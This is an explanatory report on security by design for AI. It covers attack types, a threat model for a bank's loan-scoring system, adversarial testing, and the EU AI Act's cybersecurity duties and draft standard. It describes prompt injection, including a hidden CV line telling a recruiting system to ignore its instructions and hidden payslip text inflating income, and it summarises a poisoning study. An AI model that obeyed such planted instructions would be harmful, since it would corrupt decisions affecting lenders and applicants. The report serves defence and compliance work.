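# Security by design in AI regulation: what the rules require and how far they specify threat modelling and testing

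## What security by design means for AI, and what kinds of rule can require it

Security by design means treating security as a requirement from a product's first design decision until its retirement, instead of adding it just before release. The idea comes from software engineering, and lawmakers, standards bodies and security agencies now extend it to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software and others that come from the way they learn from data. Some of their rules are legally binding and others are advisory. The rules also vary in detail, from those that may require a secure result but let the developer choose the method to those that may list the attacks to test and the score to reach.

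For a long time, software manufacturers mostly fixed security flaws after selling the product, and customers installed the patches at their own expense. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies from seven countries urged manufacturers to make products secure by design instead. In CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the agencies called a product secure by design if its maker had built in reasonable protection against attackers who try to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. They argued that this protection takes investment at every layer of design and development, and that manufacturers cannot add it afterwards. They acknowledged that such products will still have vulnerabilities. But a small set of root causes accounts for a large share of all vulnerabilities, so one good design decision can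 remove many flaws.

Security by default concerns the settings a product arrives with. The agencies compared it to seatbelts, which come with every new car at no extra charge. The *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026), a guide for small manufacturers from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, makes the same distinction between security by design, which is about how engineers build the system, and security by default, which is about how the system behaves when the user first turns it on. A secure default stays in place until the user deliberately weakens it. For example, an AI assistant might be unable to read its owner's email until the owner switches that access on.

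### Security, safety and accidental error

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent, though people often use the terms interchangeably. They define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, and security as resilience against deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line, where the receiver wants to know that the message arrived unaltered. To catch accidental errors, the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret key that the attacker lacks.

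The same goes for a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. If the bank trained it on data from good years and it misjudges people in a recession, the cause is a shift in the data. Lin and colleagues place robustness to such natural shifts under safety. The bank has a security problem if the model misjudges people because someone tampered with the loan records, even though the wrong scores may look identical.

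Official usage is less consistent. Lin and colleagues point out that in the 2025 International AI Safety Report "safety" also covers malicious use. In a footnote to their 2023 guidance, CISA and its partners used "safety" to mean better security standards that protect customers from malicious activity. "Robustness" is also ambiguous. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it for the ability to withstand attack and excludes accidental flaws such as inaccuracy from its scope. A rule that requires a "robust" system may therefore call for tests with noisy data, tests with an attacker, or both, and a developer has to work out which from the surrounding text.

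Engineers cannot handle safety and security entirely separately, though. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause a crash, which is a safety failure with a security cause. A safety measure can also weaken security. A developer who explains how a model works so that users can spot its errors may also show attackers where it is weak.

### The main attacks on AI

An attacker can interfere with a model while it learns. Data poisoning means tampering with the training data to change how the finished system behaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious emails would pass. Vassilev and colleagues list this case beside Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down in less than 24 hours after users poisoned it. Both attacks relied on the systems learning from new data after release.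 In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself or with a pre-trained component. For example, a supplier might deliver a component containing malicious code.

Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. Researchers had also assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed almost the same throughout, so the share needed fell steeply as the datasets grew. They found the same pattern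 in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Many commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, but developers can no longer count on a large dataset to dilute the poison.

Model evasion happens after release. The attacker feeds the model an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to make it give a wrong output. US federal prosecutors described a simple case from 2022, in which a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Researchers have built subtler versions, in which changes too small for a person to notice make the model misread an image.

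In a prompt injection attack, the attacker diverts a language model from its task by placing instructions in the text it receives. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives an example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which a job candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiting system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is in a document that the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction.

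AI differs most from the software that security by design was developed for in its exposure to prompt injection. SQL injection, an older attack, also disguises commands as data. The attacker types database commands into a web form, and a vulnerable website runs them. Programmers can prevent this by design with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command and which CISA and its partners recommend. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* concludes that prompt injection remains a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Security by design for a language model therefore consists largely of limiting what the model can do after an attack succeeds. If the model can operate other software, the NCSC advises designers to consider the worst an attacker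 could do with direct access to that software.

Confidentiality attacks extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions, often by studying the model's outputs. Suppose researchers train a model on the records of patients with a rare disease. An attacker who can establish that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease. One efficient method relies on models usually making smaller errors on examples from their training data. The attacker measures the model's error on the person's record and, if it is below the average for training examples, concludes that the record was in the training data.

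Names for these attacks vary. Vassilev and colleagues group them under "privacy", while traditional cybersecurity uses "confidentiality". *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, defines model inversion as inferring sensitive information about training data from a model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for reconstructing a typical member of a class in the training data. Two testers told to "test for model inversion" could reasonably run different tests.

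### A threat model for a bank's credit-scoring system

Threat modelling means deciding what a team must protect in a particular system, who might attack it and how, and which measures would counter each attack. ENISA organises it around a framework from the security specialist Adam Shostack, in which teams ask what they are building, what could go wrong, how they will respond and whether their response is good enough.

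The bank uses two models to help decide on loans. A scoring model estimates each applicant's chance of default from a row of figures, such as income, debts and repayment history. A language model from an outside supplier reads the payslips, bank statements and employers' letters that applicants upload, copies the figures into the row and writes a summary for the loan officer. Every quarter, the bank retrains the scoring model on recent loans.

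The team begins with the assets:

- the score and the summary, which must be correct
- the records of past borrowers, which serve as training data
- the documents that applicants upload
- the model weights of the scoring model
- the hidden instructions that the bank gives the language model
- the language model's permissions in the bank's other systems
- the availability of the service to honest applicants.

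The next step is to describe the attackers' aims, means and knowledge. An applicant wants a loan, controls only their own documents and knows almost nothing about the models. Security researchers call this a black-box attacker. A dishonest broker is also outside the bank but can submit hundreds of applications and compare the results. An employee might know the training data and the full design of the scoring model, which would make them a white-box attacker. A supplier with partial knowledge would fall between black-box and white-box. Testing against a white-box attacker shows how the system performs in the worst case.

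Developers should prepare for attackers without expertise as well as for experts. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

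To find the routes, the team draws the system and marks its trust boundaries, the points where data or users cross between zones that the bank trusts to different degrees. ENISA mentions STRIDE as one way to check each boundary. STRIDE is a checklist of six general threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For products with AI components, ENISA also advises teams to consider prompt injection, model poisoning and adversarial inputs. Three routes stand out at the bank.

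1. The uploaded document. An applicant adds white text on a white background to a payslip, telling the language model to record a higher income. A forged payslip would be ordinary fraud and might deceive a loan officer too. The hidden text deceives only the model, and the officer sees a genuine payslip with a wrong figure in the summary. This is indirect prompt injection.
2. The retraining data. A group of borrowers takes out many small loans, all with the same unusual combination of details, and repays every one. At the next retraining the scoring model learns to treat that combination as a sign of reliability. The group then applies for large loans and disappears. This is data poisoning, and every record in it is true.
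3. The application form. A broker submits a long series of nearly identical applications and notes how the score moves. With enough answers the broker can build a rough copy of the scoring model, a confidentiality attack, and then use the copy to find the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval, which is evasion. Recent methods for attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

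Each route then needs measures, and ENISA advises teams to include a way of checking that each measure works. The bank can counter hidden text by comparing the recorded income with payments into the applicant's account and by preventing the language model from changing credit files. To counter poisoning, it can search new records for suspicious clusters before retraining. Such filters work best when the attacker controls a large part of the data and are less effective against a few well-disguised records. The bank can slow the broker down by limiting the number of applications and revealing only the decision, not the score, but some attacks need only the decision.

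ETSI states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. ENISA recommends that a company write down which conditions it will never accept, the criteria for accepting the rest, and a reason, an owner and a review date for every exception. The bank might accept an occasional wrong income figure on small loans, provided that an officer checks the large ones by hand, or it might decide not to use the language model at all. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises that a large language model may be the wrong tool where the owner of a system cannot accept the risk that is left.

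The team should repeat the exercise when the system changes, for instance when the bank opens a new online interface or starts to collect a new type of sensitive data. ENISA warns against treating threat modelling as a one-off compliance exercise. It also acknowledges that the outcome varies with scope, assumptions, method and the analyst's judgement, so two competent teams could produce different threat models of the same bank. This makes a threat model hard for a regulator to assess. An inspector can easily confirm that one exists, but needs to know the system well to see that an important attack route is missing.

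### What each kind of test attacks

Adversarial testing probes an AI model or system with inputs or actions chosen to make it fail. At the bank, testers might prepare 500 payslips with hidden instructions and count how many change the recorded income. The resulting success rate for those attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If none of the 500 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 500) at the usual 95% level of confidence, even if real attackers' documents resemble the testers' own. At that rate, somebody who uploaded 100 documents would have about a 45% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.994^100), assuming the attempts were independent.

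Real attackers also adapt to the defence they face. Vassilev and colleagues report that one group of researchers got round 13 published defences by designing attacks for each, and they say anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it. They add that, without reliable benchmarks, results from different papers routinely can't be compared. A pass mark such as "99% resistance" therefore means little unless someone also specifies the set of attacks, what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets.

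Red-teaming is an exercise in which a team plays the attacker against a model, a system or a whole organisation. The team usually works towards a goal, such as getting a loan for a person who does not exist, and may combine hidden text with a stolen password and a persuasive phone call to the loan officer. Success proves that an attack path exists, but failure shows only that this team did not find one with the skills and time it had. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more loosely for AI, as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, including undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse, often with adversarial methods. An AI company that reports "red-teaming" may therefore have paid a few people to put hostile questions to a chatbot, or let specialists attack its offices and servers for months.

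A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into software, a network or a device to find weaknesses. At the bank, it would target the upload server, the staff login and the storage that holds the model weights, and it would produce a list of faults to repair. ENISA suggests targeted penetration tests when something has raised the risk, such as a substantial modification of the product. A clean result does not rule out the first attack route, because an applicant can upload a payslip containing hidden instructions without breaking into anything. Likewise, a language model that ignores every hidden instruction does not protect the weights on a badly configured server.

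### Kinds of rule

Nothing so far obliges the bank to do any of this. An obligation can reach it, or its supplier, in several ways.

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can enforce it. Legislators usually keep the technical content general because attacks change faster than anyone can amend a law. In the European Union, harmonised standards supply some of the missing detail. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard in support of a law, then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can rebut this with evidence. The presumption matters in the conformity assessment, a check that the company or an outside body carries out before sale. A company may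 choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance without the presumption. A European standard that the Commission has not cited for the law in question gives no presumption of conformity with that law.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI does not allow its drafters to use "must" except in direct quotation. Even so, a "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim to follow it.

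A code of practice sets out what a government, or a government together with industry, expects of a group of companies. Some codes are purely voluntary. Others are linked to a statute, so a company that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it obeys the law.

Voluntary guidance is weaker still, and the bodies that issue it usually say so. Vassilev and colleagues write that their NIST taxonomy creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. ENISA cautions that following its principles does not ensure a company's compliance with any regulation.

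Under a procurement condition, a buyer, often a government, refuses to purchase unless the seller meets certain security requirements. The condition binds only sellers who want that buyer's business, but it can turn advice into a duty enforceable under the contract. The bank could impose such a condition on the supplier of its language model.

### Four levels of specification

A rule's binding force is separate from how much it specifies. There are four levels of specification. A rule may state an outcome, name an activity, prescribe the content of that activity, or set an acceptance criterion, which is the stated result a test must reach for the system to pass. The invented examples below show how a rule for the bank might be worded at each level.

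| Level | Threat modelling | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States an outcome | The bank shall keep threats to the system under control. | The system shall resist attempts to alter its results. |
| 2. Names an activity | The bank shall carry out threat modelling. | The bank shall carry out adversarial testing. |
| 3. Prescribes the content | The threat model shall list assets, attackers and routes, and shall cover data poisoning and prompt injection. | Testers shall try hidden instructions in every type of file that applicants can upload. |
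| 4. Sets an acceptance criterion | No threat with a high rating shall remain without a measure and a check on that measure. | Hidden instructions shall change the recorded income in at most 1 of 500 test documents. |

Threat modelling and testing need separate grades because the same text is often more specific about one than the other. ENISA tells small manufacturers that a threat model should contain a diagram with trust boundaries, a short list of prioritised threats, a measure against each threat and a way to verify that measure, which is level 3. Its overview of activities across the product life cycle names targeted penetration testing and an event that might trigger it, but does not list what the tester should try, so it is level 2 for testing. The fourth level also means something different for each. A threat model is an analysis and has no success rate, so a criterion for it can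 only concern completeness, while a criterion for a test concerns how the system behaved under attack.

A rule can be legally binding without being specific. Article 15 of the EU AI Act imposes a legal duty stated as an outcome: high-risk AI systems, meaning those in uses or products that the Act lists as needing its fullest set of requirements, must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. ENISA's instructions for threat modelling are far more detailed but are not binding. If the bank copied them into its contract with the supplier of the language model, the supplier would have to follow them, but the instructions would still be at level 3.

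## The EU AI Act: an appropriate level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Most of the security duties fall on the provider, the party that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, has fewer security duties. A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

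The Act's fullest requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, among them recruitment, biometric identification and judging the creditworthiness of individuals. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

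The bank in the earlier example built its system for its own lending, so it is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. A provider may exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasons. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so the bank cannot use it for the scoring model. If the bank ran the language model that reads documents as a separate system, it might argue that copying figures from payslips is a narrow procedural task, even though that model is the part most exposed to prompt injection.

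### The wording of Article 15

Article 15 is the Act's central provision on security. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording.

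Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions for cybersecurity must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", which the Act does not explain.

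The provider must judge how much protection is "appropriate" and, where the Act says "where appropriate", whether it needs a particular kind at all. It may later have to defend these judgements to an authority. A bank that trained its scoring model once, on its own old records, might decide that it needs few measures against data poisoning, but a bank that retrains every quarter on new loans would find that hard to justify. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a web page with the full text, opens with a summary that lists most of the attacks but omits "where appropriate". The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

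Article 15 does not mention threat modelling or prescribe a method for it. It requires no penetration test, red-teaming or other security test, and it sets no pass mark. It lists attacks that the provider's measures may have to address, but the provider can choose and justify those measures without following any set procedure for analysis or testing. The article is at level 1 for both threat modelling and testing because it states an outcome.

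The list does not mention prompt injection. The hidden text on a payslip arguably counts as an adversarial example, which the Act describes as an input designed to make the model err. Even if it does not, the general duty of resilience covers any attempt to alter a system's outputs through a vulnerability. The omission therefore matters less to a court than to developers, who may overlook prompt injection if they use the list as a checklist.

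The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to interpret. A sensible reading includes an applicant who hides instructions in a payslip, because applicants have permission to upload documents but not to change the result. An employee who tampers with loan records is less clearly a third party. The clause on data poisoning is not limited to third parties, so it would cover the employee's attack.

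The recitals, which explain a law's purpose but create no duties, describe a wider range of targets than the article. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, reproduces beside the article, attackers may target AI-specific assets such as training data and trained models, or exploit weaknesses in the underlying computer infrastructure, and providers should take both into account. The bank's upload server and staff logins, as well as its models, are therefore relevant to Article 15.

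### Terms that the Act leaves open

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare the legal text with machine learning research and point out that the Act leaves "lifecycle", "consistently" and "vulnerability" undefined. A lifecycle could end when the provider stops selling the system or when the last customer switches it off, and new attacks may emerge during the ten years that can separate the two. If someone publishes a new attack and the system's resistance drops for a month, it is unclear whether the system has still performed "consistently". Researchers can build adversarial examples for almost any image classifier, so it is debatable whether this weakness is a vulnerability of one product or a property of the technology.

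Nolte and colleagues also examine the line between robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) requires them simply to be "resilient" against attackers. Taken literally, the duty is stricter against attackers than against accidents. No provider of a language model could meet an absolute duty to resist attacks because, as the NCSC warns, some risk of prompt injection always remains. The next sentence of Article 15(5) requires solutions to be appropriate to the risks, which suggests that the legislators did not intend an absolute duty. No court has confirmed this interpretation, because the duty does not apply yet.

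Article 15 regulates systems, but researchers mostly measure the robustness of models. A weak model can be part of a resilient system. At the bank, hidden text may fool the language model every time, but the attack still fails if the software compares the recorded income with payments into the applicant's account. A system can also be insecure despite a well-defended model, for example if an attacker has stolen the server's password. Testing the model alone therefore cannot show whether the system complies.

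It is also debatable whether Article 15 covers theft of the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, interprets it as a rule about how systems behave under attempted interference, not about preventing theft or copying of the model. The main sentence of paragraph 5 supports that reading, since copying the model weights does not change the system's use, outputs or performance. But the same paragraph mentions confidentiality attacks, which include extracting a model's parameters, so the bank would be unwise to ignore the broker who rebuilds its scoring model from the answers. Article 55 sets separate security duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

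The largest open question is what "appropriate" means. Article 8 helps somewhat by requiring providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, connects the Act's idea of risk with proportionality and with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a test from safety regulation. Under ALARP, an operator reduces a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The comparison is useful, but ALARP is not the Act's own test. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost.

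### What the other articles add

Article 9 comes closest in the Act to requiring threat modelling. The provider must run a risk management system throughout the lifecycle, which means identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimating them, reviewing them against data from actual use, and taking measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. This process begins with harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, whereas a threat model begins with what an attacker might want. An applicant who uses hidden text to obtain an undeserved loan mainly harms the bank, so the bank could carry out a thorough Article 9 process and barely consider that attack. Article 15 is not limited to those kinds of harm, and a system whose outputs any applicant could alter would probably breach it, whoever bore the loss.

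Article 9 also requires providers to test a high-risk system before its release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including cybersecurity. A provider therefore needs some test evidence on security, but it chooses the kind of test, the attacks and the threshold. In terms of the four levels, the law names an activity (level 2) and obliges the provider to write its own acceptance criterion.

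Fixing the threshold beforehand stops the provider from declaring a poor result good enough after seeing it, but the threshold can still be lenient. Suppose the bank decides that hidden instructions may change the recorded income in at most 5% of test documents. A system that fails at exactly that rate passes the test, although a broker who submits 20 documents with hidden instructions has about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95^20), if the attempts are independent. An authority could object that 5% is not appropriate for lending, but the law contains no figure it could cite.

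Before releasing a system, the provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11). Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including testing procedures and metrics, dated and signed test reports, and the cybersecurity measures in place. It does not list a threat model. A provider that has one will probably include it, since it is the natural way to explain why the measures are appropriate, but an inspector could not call the documentation incomplete just because it lacked one.

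Article 13 also requires providers to give deployers instructions that include the level of cybersecurity against which they tested and validated the system. Providers can do this only if they have run a security test, which no article describes, and if cybersecurity has a level they can state. Article 15 requires them to declare metrics only for accuracy. It also has the Commission encourage new methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but it covers cybersecurity only under "any other relevant performance metrics".

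Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for its whole organisation. Among other things, the system must specify which tests to carry out before, during and after development, and how often, but the provider decides both. A provider that does not fully apply the relevant harmonised standards must record how it will meet the requirements instead. Banks can satisfy Article 17 by following the governance rules in EU financial law, except for its requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

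Article 26 does not require deployers to model threats or test security. They must use the system according to its instructions, monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. The provider's instructions can make these duties more specific. For example, if the instructions require a limit on queries per user, a deployer that removes the limit may breach Article 26.

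Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the most serious cases. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention attacks, but *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) infers that an attack becomes reportable if somebody relies on the corrupted output and one of the listed harms results. The phrase "directly or indirectly" supports this inference. Many successful attacks would still go unreported. If the bank discovered that a broker had copied its scoring model, it would probably have nothing to report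 under Article 73, but a leak of borrowers' records could be reportable because it could breach data protection law.

A provider that fails to meet its obligations, including those in Article 15, can be fined under Article 99 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. Because the cybersecurity duty is so general, an authority must establish what level of security was appropriate before it can show that a provider fell short.

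### From legal text to checks

Several research groups have tried to turn these provisions into something an engineer or auditor can use. The duties are scattered widely across the Act, and *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* counts at least 20 that concern security, safety or robustness. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists such duties in a table, and many of them bind someone other than the provider. For example, the outside bodies that assess AI systems must meet "suitable" cybersecurity requirements, and national authorities need an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

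Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, measured how much of Articles 9 to 15 deals with weaknesses particular to AI. They divided the articles into 87 separate requirements, using verbs such as "shall" to mark where one ended and the next began. Four raters judged that 27 requirements (31%) addressed a source of risk specific to AI, 40 prescribed a process and 20 prescribed documentation. All 18 requirements in Article 9 were about process. In Article 15, six of the eight addressed AI-specific risks. The researchers used the raters' labels to compile a list of 40 risk sources, which includes every attack named in Article 15.

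Schnitzer and colleagues infer that the legislators deliberately left it to providers to identify most risks. This fits EU product law, which usually leaves the detail to standards, but a count of requirements cannot prove intent. The 31% figure is also less certain than it looks, because the raters all came from one institution and had backgrounds in AI engineering and research, not law. They agreed least about which requirements were AI-specific, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Schnitzer and colleagues warn companies against using the list as a compliance checklist, since Article 9 also obliges providers to look for foreseeable risks that the Act does not name.

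In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) went further and matched the Act's requirements with activities that an assessor can verify. For robustness to attacks they list only red-teaming, which they took from an audit manual and the research literature. The assessor examines whether anyone has carried out adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. Red-teaming is a reasonable way to gather evidence for Article 15, but the article does not require it, and the researchers describe their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. A company that overlooked this could wrongly believe that the law demands red-teaming or that red-teaming is enough. The activity is only at level 2, because the assessor checks that testing took place but has no list of attacks or required result to check it against.

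*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, reduces the article to yes-or-no checks, such as whether the company has completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. Such checks are quick and two auditors will usually give the same answer, but a "yes" is not evidence of how hard the testers tried. The institute applies the article to both providers and deployers, which is broader than the Act, since Article 16 places the duty to comply with Article 15 on providers.

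Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, wrote guiding questions instead. They worked with a bank's compliance and development teams on a hypothetical system that reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist using another company's general-purpose model. Their questions on Article 15 cover the provider's cybersecurity indicators and thresholds, which the law does not specify. The questions leave room for judgement, but the provider needs information to answer them, and Punzi and colleagues found that getting it was the main obstacle. The company that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for all of it, yet may be unable to obtain technical details of a closed model from the supplier. Without them, it has little chance of checking whether someone poisoned the model's training data.

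Article 25 partly remedies this by requiring the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by the fines in Article 99, which strengthens the bank's position when it asks the supplier of its language model for test results. The bank and the supplier must still negotiate what the supplier has to hand over, guided by the "state of the art".

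### Who assesses the system, and from when

Article 43 requires every high-risk system to go through a conformity assessment before release. Depending on the system, the provider either carries out the assessment itself or needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

| System | Who assesses it | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
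| All other systems in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment | The provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | As the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements added to the assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The bank therefore decides for itself what level of cybersecurity is appropriate, which tests to run and what result counts as a pass, and then declares that it has complied. An authority can demand the documentation afterwards, but nobody outside the bank has to examine the system before it starts to score applicants. The planned quarterly retraining does not trigger a new assessment if the bank described it in the first one. Data poisoning would take effect through this kind of routine update, so protection against it depends on the bank's continuing duties under Articles 9 and 15.

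Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without a cybersecurity standard, the manufacturer could therefore need outside assessment by a notified body.

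The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. The legislators said they delayed the duties mainly because the standards and guidance that providers needed were late, as were the national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. In their view, keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification. They said they did not want to reduce protection, but the amendment postpones the duty to meet Article 15 by 16 months for Annex III systems and by 12 months for AI in products.

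The duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit by then may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

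This grace period could discourage security by design. A provider that rebuilds an old system to withstand new attacks may bring it under all the high-risk duties, which it would avoid by leaving the weakness in place. This depends on whether the rebuild counts as a significant change, a term the Act does not define. A routine security patch probably doesn't count, but separating the language model from the bank's other software might.

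Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not apply in full.

The legislators moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly, because the Act might overlap with the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection, but the Commission may word them differently, so manufacturers cannot yet know whether the new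 requirements will include Article 15's list of attacks. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, so the Act's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, may also matter to them.

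## The draft European standard: threat analysis, tests and acceptance criteria

CEN and CENELEC are drafting *prEN 18282* (2026), "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems", to give Article 15(5) of the AI Act technical content. The Commission had asked the two standards bodies for standards to support the Act. The prefix "pr" marks the document as a draft, and its title page carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. National standards bodies collected comments on it in mid-2026, and it has no legal effect yet.

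DIN (2026), the German standards body, charges from €149.80 for the full draft. A free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, but omits clauses 5 to 12, which hold the requirements. The headings of those clauses show which subjects the draft covers and in what order, but not what a provider must do under each heading or what result a test must reach.

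### The threat analysis

Clause 5 sets out a framework relating threats, vulnerabilities and measures. The next four clauses together amount to threat modelling, although no heading uses that term.

1. Relevant circumstances (clause 6): the system's scope and context, the assets that matter for security, and the conditions in which the system operates.
2. Vulnerabilities (clause 7): the weaknesses specific to AI, and a process for finding them.
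3. Threats (clause 8): the attacks specific to AI, and a process for finding those.
4. Risks (clause 9): which risks are relevant, which ones the provider may accept, and how they connect to the provider's wider risk controls.

The draft considers vulnerabilities before attackers, whereas many threat models start with who might attack and why. A team that starts with vulnerabilities may overlook an attacker who doesn't need to exploit one, such as the borrowers who poison the bank's data by repaying real loans. The order may matter little in practice, because clauses 7 and 8 each include a part linking vulnerabilities and threats.

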